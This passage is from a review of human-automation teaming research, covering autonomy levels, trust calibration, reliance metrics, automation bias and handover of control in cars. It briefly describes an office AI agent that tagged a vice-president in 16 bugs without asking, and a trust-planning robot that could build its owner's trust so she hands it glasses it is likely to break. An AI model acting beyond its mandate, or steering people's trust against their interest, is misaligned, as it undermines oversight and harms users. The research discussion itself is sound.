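Some practitioners have also found levels of automation hard to use. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA report on several airlines that had defined levels for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. The airlines gave this up because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in many combinations that do not form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker went through two well-known sets of levels and asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

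### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues start from what team members need from each other rather than from levels of automation. They call a dependency "hard" if a member cannot do the job without help, as when a robot has to move a crate that is too heavy for it. A dependency is "soft" if the member could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. They suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

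Their method, interdependence analysis, begins with an ordinary breakdown of the task into subtasks. For each subtask, the designer lists the knowledge, skills and abilities it requires. The designer then considers each member in turn as the performer, with the others in support, and rates everyone's capacity for that role. Johnson and colleagues use four colours for the ratings, but words will do here:

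- A performer can be reliable, not fully reliable, not sufficient alone, or unable to do the subtask.
- A supporter's help can save effort, improve reliability, be required, or be impossible.

In an invented example, a drone and its operator search a hillside for a missing hiker, and the radio link between them has a half-second delay.

| Subtask | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
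|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to search first | Not sufficient alone | Required | Not fully reliable | Saves effort |
| Keep the drone steady in wind | Reliable | Impossible | Unable | Impossible |
| Spot a possible person in the video | Not fully reliable | Improves reliability | Not fully reliable | Improves reliability |
| Confirm that it is the hiker | Unable | Impossible | Not sufficient alone | Required |

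The drone has a map but no information about what the hiker told his family, so the operator has to help it choose where to search. The delay prevents the operator from helping to keep the drone steady, so the designers have to make the drone's own stabilisation very reliable. The operator can recognise the hiker, but only if the drone flies close enough to take a clear picture.

The designer has a real choice only in spotting a possible person. Suppose the drone watches the video and asks the operator about doubtful shapes. The designer can now work out what each member must be able to observe, predict and direct:

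- **Observe:** the operator must see the picture and where the drone took it.
- **Predict:** the operator must know when the drone will ask for help, and what it will do while it waits.
- **Direct:** the operator's answer must change what the drone does, by sending it in for a closer look or back to its search.

Observability, predictability and directability are also themes in the MITRE guide, but here each requirement comes from how the operator and machine share a particular subtask. If the designer decides that the operator will watch the video unaided, other requirements replace these three.

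The last step is to check how each solution affects the rest of the table, because help often creates a new dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. The drone now needs an answer from the operator, and it uses battery while it waits. Johnson and colleagues also describe a robot that showed its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through, but decided for itself if no answer came in time. The drone could do the same, or it could mark the spot and come back later.

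The table also reveals a danger but doesn't remove it. If the drone is wrongly confident that a shape is a rock, it won't send the picture to the operator. This is the radiologist's problem again. The designer might have the drone send a sample of the shapes it has dismissed, or let the operator watch the video as well. The analysis helps a designer find such options, but it doesn't show how much reliability each would add, so someone still has to test them.

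### A robotics contest

Johnson's group used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. DARPA limited the data that teams could send to encourage them to make their robots more autonomous. Johnson's group accepted a penalty for sending more data so that the operator and the robot could work together. Their team came first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

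Their attempt to automate part of the hose task shows why they wanted the operator involved. They first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. The replay often failed, because the robot could not check its grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. They next let the operator preview each step, but if a step was bad, the operator could only abort and start again. The automation worked well only after they let the operator change, repeat or skip steps.

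The operator could also move the robot's arms in two ways, by dragging a virtual arm on the screen or by setting the joints individually. In the hose task, the operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands. Yet Johnson and colleagues report that the team would have failed three of its five runs without the joint controls, which a designer might well have removed as clutter.

The win is encouraging, but it is one contest, and the teams differed in much more than their design method. Johnson's group had also put a great deal of effort into reliable walking software. No one tested how the same programmers would have designed the same robot's controls without interdependence analysis. Johnson and colleagues themselves say a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it.

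### Playbooks

Interdependence analysis helps designers choose which arrangements to support, but someone must still choose among them during the work. In adaptive automation, the machine decides when to take over a task, for example when the operator seems overloaded. Some algorithms learn which cases to pass to a human. Johnson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on such systems for years, say the main difficulty is knowing what to adjust and when, partly because it is hard to predict how a change will affect everything else.

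A delegation interface lets the operator decide how to divide the work. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) describe one kind, called a playbook after the books of rehearsed moves used in American football. A quarterback can call a play in a few words because the team already knows roughly what it involves. Similarly, a drone operator could call "search the north slope", and the software would work out the routes.

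The operator can add as much detail as the situation calls for. On a quiet day, she might call the play and leave the rest to the software. If she knows the hiker was heading for a hut, she can tell the software to search there first. She can also tell it to stay away from a rescue helicopter and keep one drone in reserve, or she can draw the whole route herself. The software fills in whatever she has left open, within the limits she has set.

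Miller and Parasuraman see a trade-off between what the whole system can achieve, how much work the operator has to do, and how unpredictable the automation is. If she specifies every turn, she knows what the drones will do but has no time for anything else. If she specifies only the goal, she has plenty of time but the route may surprise her. A playbook lets her choose the balance for each task instead of working at one level of automation that the designer fixed in advance.

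Playbooks also have drawbacks. Someone must write the plays beforehand, and an emergency may not fit any of them. Giving instructions takes time, and an operator has the least time when she is overloaded and most needs to delegate. She also has to know the automation well enough to judge when a short instruction will do.

While working on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning also asked how several operators should share a control room with many automated systems. Should the crew deal with each system separately or through a single software agent that manages them all? And should one operator talk to that agent, or everyone? They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. A playbook for a single operator does not answer these questions either, because two people could call conflicting plays.

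### Levels for AI agents

Delegation has become an everyday matter with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps using other software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, which they define by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
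| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and either can take over parts |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, or before risky actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it or shut it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. A designer can require a user to approve each payment a very capable agent makes, or let a simple program run unsupervised. The researchers also suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

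The office agent that tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs might have asked who was working on the bugs if the user had been a consultant. With the user as approver, it would have asked only if somebody had listed tagging a senior manager as a risky action. The user's role alone would not have prevented the mistake, because it also matters which events prompt the agent to ask.

A single grade for a whole agent also has the same problem as the airlines' ladder, because one agent might let its user collaborate on a plan, file bugs without asking and need approval to spend money. Scales can leave out relevant systems too. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the 2016 version of the engineering society SAE's levels for automated driving excludes automatic emergency braking, even though that system takes over part of the driving. A buyer would learn more from a certificate that graded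 each kind of action separately, much as Parasuraman and colleagues grade each stage.

Assigning a role to a user does not guarantee that they will perform it. Someone who has to approve 200 actions a day may start to click "yes" without reading, which effectively makes them an observer. The designer could have the agent ask for approval only where a mistake would be serious, but the user would then know less about what the agent has been doing when it does ask.

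## How can trust be matched to what the machine can do?

Someone who clicks "yes" 200 times a day without reading is relying on the agent completely, whether or not the agent is reliable. People also make the opposite mistake, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call unwarranted reliance "misuse" and unwarranted rejection "disuse".

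Calibrated trust would avoid both mistakes. Lee and See use "calibration" only for whether the level of trust is right, and add two requirements, resolution and specificity. In an example with invented figures, a post office has a machine that reads addresses and a clerk who decides which readings to check.

| Address | Machine reads correctly | Clerk expects |
|---|---|---|
| Printed | 99% | 90% |
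| Neat handwriting | 90% | 85% |
| Scrawl | 60% | 80% |

If the three kinds of address are equally common, the machine reads 83% correctly and the clerk expects 85%, so her trust is about right on average. But her trust has poor resolution, meaning that it doesn't distinguish finely between levels of capability. It varies by only 10 points when the machine's accuracy varies by 39. As a result, she will check too many printed addresses and too few scrawled ones.

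Specificity is how well a person's trust distinguishes between parts of the machine and between moments. A clerk with high functional specificity trusts the machine's reading of postcodes separately from its reading of street names. A clerk with high temporal specificity trusts the machine less in the afternoon, when dust has built up on the lens, and more again after someone cleans the lens.

In Lee and See's account, trust comes between what people believe about a machine and what they intend to do. Trust does not always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A trusting temperament does not necessarily make people careless, either. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

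### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

Each basis of trust can help the clerk anticipate different failures. The machine's record shows her that it reads scrawl poorly. If she learns that it checks addresses against last year's list of streets, she can expect trouble with a new housing estate before the first letter arrives. If she learns that it was designed only for domestic post, she will watch the foreign letters. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one.

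Experience changes trust too. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, by researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the change as a cycle. The inputs are characteristics of the people, the technology and the setting. Trust develops from these through team processes such as planning, coordinating and monitoring one another, and it then affects outputs such as team performance. Those outputs become inputs to the next cycle.

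Each cycle is a "performance episode", a stretch of work with a goal and a result. For example, a system that monitors a radio telescope might flag a reading it cannot identify. The episode ends when an astronomer investigates and tells the system what caused the reading. Early on, she might check every alert and read every explanation the system gives. If the alerts prove sound, she can check fewer of them, and the explanations may matter less to her.

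CHAI-T gives the team regular occasions to adjust trust but doesn't specify how much to adjust it. It is a conceptual framework, and each research group has to choose which influences to include, from more than 470 that earlier studies have linked to trust in AI, and then find by experiment how much trust works best. The CSIRO researchers insist that the best level of trust is not the highest.

### Why more trust is not the aim

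Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right on 80. Its users accept 90% of its right advice, which gives them 72 correct answers. They also reject 30% of its wrong advice, which adds six more because rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The team gets 78 right, two fewer than the AI alone.

If users rejected 60% of the wrong advice, they would score 84. They would break even at 40%, catching eight errors but losing eight correct answers by rejecting good advice.

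Now suppose an advertising campaign persuades users to accept 95% of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. They would score 77. If they accepted all of it, they would score 80, the same as the AI, as with the inspector who always followed the machine. To beat the AI, users have to reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

How much more often depends on the machine. Write *p* for the share of cases it gets right, *a* for the share of right advice that users accept, and *r* for the share of wrong advice they reject. The team beats the machine when

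(1 − *p*) × *r* > *p* × (1 − *a*).

If a machine is right on 95 cases in 100 and users accept only 90% of its right advice, they lose 9.5 correct answers. They can gain at most five by catching all its errors, so they cannot outperform the machine alone. As machines improve, users who reject the same share of right advice lose more correct answers and have fewer errors to catch.

Calibrating trust may not be enough to improve results, and the National Academies committee cites several studies in which it was not. One explanation is error correlation, the degree to which person and machine make errors on the same cases. A user who rightly doubts the machine's answer gains little if she would have given the same one herself. The committee also notes that relying on a machine that is worse than its user at a task can make sense if it frees her for something more important.

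### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers commonly count two errors, over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this mixes up different problems. If a machine is right 95% of the time on some kind of case, and the user is right less often, following the machine is the better choice. Researchers using the usual count would still record over-reliance on the one case in 20 where the machine fails.

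Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. Write *a* now for the person's final answer, *y*(AI) for the AI's answer and *y*(H) for the answer the person gave before seeing it. The reliance level is

γ = Pr[ *a* = *y*(AI) | *y*(AI) ≠ *y*(H) ].

The appropriate level of reliance on the machine is that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both the person's and the machine's answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the more likely one. A real person can do worse by following the machine too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases.

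Suppose a user and a machine disagree on 100 two-option cases. Sixty are routine, and the machine is right on 90% of them. The other 40 are unusual, and the machine is right on only 25% of them, so the user is right on the other 75%.

- Always following the machine gets 64 right.
- The ideal decision-maker follows it only on the routine cases and gets 84.
- The real user follows it on 50 routine and 20 unusual cases and gets 66.

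The user follows the machine 70 times, when the ideal number is 60. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 70 times would choose all 60 routine cases and 10 unusual ones, and would get 79 right. So over-reliance explains only five of the 18 correct answers the user is missing. The user loses the other 13 by failing to tell the routine cases from the unusual ones. Guo and colleagues divide each number by the largest possible gain over the better member alone, which here is 20. This gives a "reliance loss" of 0.25 and a "discrimination loss" of 0.65.

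The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling this user to be more sceptical could correct at most five answers, while showing her which cases are unusual could correct many more.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Bansal's group suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did over-rely on it, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on.

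In an older experiment on fake hotel reviews, telling people the AI's accuracy helped them distinguish cases better than highlighting words did. But the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. A team in such an experiment has almost no chance of complementarity, whatever the display.

These losses are harder to estimate than the example suggests. When every case is different, nobody can observe how often the machine is right on a given kind of case. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the collected data as the full population of cases, so the ideal decision-maker almost knows the answers in advance, which exaggerates the loss. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The method also requires recording each person's answer before they see the machine's,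 which a workplace would usually have no reason to do.

### Showing confidence

One way to help people judge which answers to trust is to show how confident the machine is in each. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that this could improve trust calibration without improving decisions, and the National Academies committee based its caution partly on their study. The displayed confidence also has to be accurate, because showing 99% confidence in a wrong answer makes the mistake more convincing.

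Language models make it harder to match trust to ability, because people judge a model's confidence partly by how it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in three models' answers with the models' internal confidence. People's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the study did not test whether people made better decisions.

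Showing uncertainty in finer detail may not help people match their trust to a model's accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with displays of uncertainty for individual tokens (roughly, words), for relations, and for the whole output. Participants' average confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly between the four conditions, ranging from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. They were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the display did not change that difference. The token display did make people more confident in their *own* answers than the relation display did, but that is useful only if those answers were better.

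### Explanations and sources

Explanations can expose a machine's mistakes only if people check them, and people often don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Anyone can check a solved maze by tracing the line, but an explanation of why a defendant may reoffend is much harder to check.

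The style of the explanation may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that the conditions substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy, though the choice of dataset did affect it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative of these experiments with language models. In it, 308 people answered factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictitious model called Theta, half of them right. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The last column below averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and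 wrong answers.

| Theta's answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, which is consistent with a general rise in trust. Sources increased agreement with Theta's correct answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones. Theta alone scored 50%, and people beat that score only when they had sources, and then only by small margins.

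Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, claimed "more than two thirds" but gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, a ratio of about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. An interface could point out such contradictions, but that wouldn't help with explanations that are consistent and false.

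The result for sources needs some caution because all the links were real and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots sometimes invent theirs. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on one, and several wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible. The questions were also unusual, because people found Theta's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones before any explanation or source appeared. The pattern might differ with easier questions.

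### Making people think first

Another approach is to use "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept the machine's answer. For example, the screen may hide the recommendation until the user has committed to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but that people disliked the ones that worked best. Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three kinds of forcing function reduced bias from the AI's recommendations.

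An AI agent often shows its user a plan before acting, so the user may have to check several steps, not just one answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks with a plan and draft from a language model. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing or misplaced step. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts.

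Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People asked about assumptions did accept the fewest faulty outputs, but they differed significantly only from those asked what-if questions about changing a step, not from those given no prompts. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two prompts by asking its users would probably have picked the one that led people to accept more faulty outputs.

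A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the four groups in exactly the reverse order. In it, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the output correctly than people with no prompts, at 0.45 to 1. This looks like a coding error in one of the analyses, but only a check of the data could confirm it. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence that either prompt is better than none.

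### Automation bias among experts

Most of these participants were members of the public, whose work did not depend on the answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether professionals might resist bad advice better. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system, and to assign each image a category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

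| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. If these rates applied across the 40 images, the inexperienced readers would have scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. The suggestions were right on 70% of the images.

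*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice. Real systems may mislead radiologists less often. The figures also compare how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions. Some of the images that came with wrong suggestions may have been difficult anyway, and the figures do not show how the radiologists would have done on them without the AI.

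In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 clean results both times. With three readers at each level of experience, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it does show that the AI changed inexperienced readers' judgements of the same scans.

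False reassurance may be more dangerous than a false alarm. The AuntMinnie trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. The readers also looked at the suspicious areas less often and for less time, so the AI seems to have affected where they searched as well as what they decided.

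Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce the bias. He also suggested teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These proposals are reasonable, but his experiment did not test them, and the evidence on confidence displays is mixed.

### Predicting how trust changes

A team that wants to manage trust would benefit from predicting it. One mathematical model treats the user as someone estimating the machine's success rate, who updates the estimate after each success or failure by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Trust is then

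α / (α + β),

where α counts successes and β counts failures. Both start above zero, to represent first impressions.

Suppose a user starts with α = 4 and β = 1, so her trust is 0.80. A success adds one to α and raises her trust to 0.83. People often react more strongly to failures, so a modeller might let each failure add three to β. A failure on the first day then cuts her trust from 0.80 to 0.50. If the machine succeeds 20 times first, her trust reaches 0.96, and a failure then cuts it only to 0.86. The model therefore predicts that early failures reduce trust the most.

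Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang tested a model of this kind in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), using data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. With starting points and weights fitted to each person, the model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than that of earlier methods. Some people updated their trust steadily, as the model predicts, but the trust of others swung up and down or stayed low.

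Similarly, the National Academies committee reports that people tend to split into high-trust and low-trust groups when highly reliable automation fails. Their general disposition to trust does not explain this split well. A model with the same weights for everyone would predict an average that fits neither group.

The model also uses a single number for the whole machine, so it lacks functional specificity. The post-office clerk would need separate counts for print and messy handwriting. Because the model doesn't discount old results, hundreds of past successes would keep trust high after a software update made the machine worse.

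In a second model, the machine uses an estimate of the user's trust to plan its actions. Trust is a hidden state, which the machine cannot observe but can infer from what the user does. Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process. They specify how trust changes after each action, how likely the user is to intervene at each level of trust, and how good or bad each outcome is. The machine then picks the actions with the best expected results over the whole task.

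Suppose a robot is clearing a table and starts with a 50% estimate that its owner has high trust in it. Owners with high trust intervene 10% of the time, and those with low trust intervene 60% of the time. The robot picks up a plastic bottle, and the owner doesn't intervene. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high trust rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%. The robot can now reach for a wine glass, or move more bottles first to build trust.

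Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested such a robot in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), with 201 people in simulation and 20 people working with a real robot. Planning around trust improved the team's performance at clearing a table. They also found signs that maximising trust would not necessarily improve performance, since it is better for the person to step in if the robot is likely to drop a glass.

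Moving the bottles first builds trust in the robot's handling of glasses because people generalise from one to the other, although success with bottles is weak evidence of success with glasses. If the robot handles glasses well, this trust prevents some needless interventions. If it doesn't, and its designers have given too much weight to speed or too little to breakages, the same planning would lead its owner to trust it with glasses it is likely to break.

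## What makes a handover of control safe?

If a robot starts to drop a wine glass, its owner has to take control at once, with no warning. Most research on such handovers is about cars, because a car that drives itself for part of a journey has to return control to someone who may have been reading a book.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose a car is steering and braking by itself on a motorway and comes to roadworks where the lane markings have disappeared. A successful handover to the driver has six steps, and each can fail.

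| Step | On the motorway | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The machine detects its limit | The car registers that it is losing the markings | It follows an old marking towards a barrier |
| It alerts the person | A chime sounds and a symbol flashes | The driver takes the chime for a phone message |
| The person works out what is happening | She looks up and sees the roadworks and a lorry beside her | She sees the roadworks but misses the lorry |
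| She decides what to do | She chooses to brake and stay in her lane | She chooses a gap that the lorry is about to fill |
| She acts | She takes the wheel and brakes | She brakes so hard that the car behind hits her |
| Both sides confirm the transfer | The car shows that it has stopped steering | She thinks the car is still steering |

A delay in one step leaves less time for the rest. If the car takes too long to detect the missing markings, even an alert driver may have only a second to look, decide and brake. If the car never detects them, it won't alert the driver, and she has to notice the problem herself.

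The last step, confirming that the driver has taken control, is easy to forget because she may already have her hands on the wheel by then. But if she is only resting a hand there and the car treats this as taking over, nobody is steering.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the person's part of a handover is so difficult. She was writing mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which usually included taking over when something went wrong.

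An operator who only monitors a plant gets no practice at controlling it. Bainbridge argues that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a beginner. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. When an out-of-practice operator takes over and the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own adjustment. He also needs more skill than usual, because the plant is probably behaving abnormally when he takes over.

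Knowledge fades too, and the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry has no time for this and will have to act on very little information.

Designers also can't rely on the operator to keep watching closely. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little happened there. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

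Her remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If a plant can shut down cheaply, it should do so automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must also be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators can thoroughly learn a few responses that give them time to think. They can keep their skills by controlling the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems.

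Bainbridge also wants automation to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. McDermott and colleagues' guide, by contrast, requires a failing system to degrade slowly enough for the operator to recover. A designer could satisfy both by having the machine lose its abilities gradually but clearly alert the operator to the first loss.

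The argument implies that the more reliable a machine becomes, the more training its operators may need, because they get so few real failures to learn from. Bainbridge supports the argument with reasoning and a handful of studies, but doesn't estimate how fast skills fade or how much practice would preserve them. The pooled experiments on the lumberjack effect suggest the same, but have the weaknesses already described.

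### How long drivers take

Driving researchers have measured take-over time, one part of the handover, many times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from an alert, or from a critical event on the road if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. This definition leaves out how long the car took to detect its limit and everything that happened after the driver's first action.

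The studies gave 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

To isolate the effect of each factor, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study. The table gives some of the average differences.

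| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time available, compared with short | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | +1.33 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
| An alert, compared with no alert | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover much more than watching a film on a fixed screen. One likely reason is that the driver has to put the phone down and return her hands to the wheel, which can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. Sound and vibration seem to work better than a visual alert alone. Each cut the average takeover time by 1.41 seconds, although only a few studies made these comparisons.

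Urgency shortens take-over times, whereas distraction lengthens them. Across all the studies, take-over times averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with low urgency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Take-over time therefore depends on how quickly drivers think they need to act as well as how quickly they can. This may explain why the researchers found no consistent effect of age. Older people have slower reactions, but they may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

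Drivers on real roads could be slower or faster than these figures suggest. Many participants took over several times and got faster with practice, and the averages left out drivers who did not respond. Both make the times look shorter. But nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so participants may have felt less need to hurry than they would on a road. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects may hold on real roads even if the times do not.

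Averages are also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one takeover in 47 would then last more than 7 seconds, and about one in 370 more than 10. A driver who has fallen asleep might not respond at all, and a curve fitted to alert volunteers would not predict how often that happens.

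### Why a fast takeover may be a bad one

Suppose two drivers approach a broken-down car in their lane. One takes the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerves into an occupied lane. The other takes 4 seconds, checks her mirror and brakes smoothly. The first driver has the better take-over time but causes a crash.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish how fast a driver takes over from how well. Several of the studies they cite found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload braked or steered quickly but hazardously. To judge quality, researchers need other measures, such as how close the car came to a collision and how sharply it braked or turned. They have no standard set of these measures, so results are hard to pool.

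The choice of measure can change which design looks best. Alerts that show the hazard's location did not make drivers take over faster on average. They might still help drivers steer the right way, but a designer who looked only at take-over time would have no reason to include them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average take-over time should not necessarily be a design target. They would rather give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

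### What the UN rule requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes some of this law for "automated lane keeping systems" in the countries that apply it. Such a system steers, accelerates and brakes without further input from the driver, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Separate UN rules cover driver assistance systems, which never take over the whole driving task, so the driver stays responsible throughout.

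When a lane keeping system reaches its limit, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. It must intensify the request within 4 seconds and keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means switching on the hazard lights and braking to a stop. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.

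A car covers a lot of road in that time. The distances below assume that it holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the highest deceleration normally intended for the manoeuvre under the regulation.

| Speed | First 4 seconds | First 10 seconds | Braking to a stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m |

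For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there if the driver does nothing. At a steady 130 km/h, this means issuing it about 525 metres ahead, or 19 seconds before the car would come to rest. The car may slow down after issuing the demand, which shortens the distance.

However, drivers do not always get 10 seconds' warning. For an unplanned event, the car does not have to make the demand until it detects the problem. If a load falls from a lorry 100 metres ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h could reach it in less than 3 seconds. Because the driver has no time to take over in the most urgent cases, the regulation requires the car to brake or steer in its own emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

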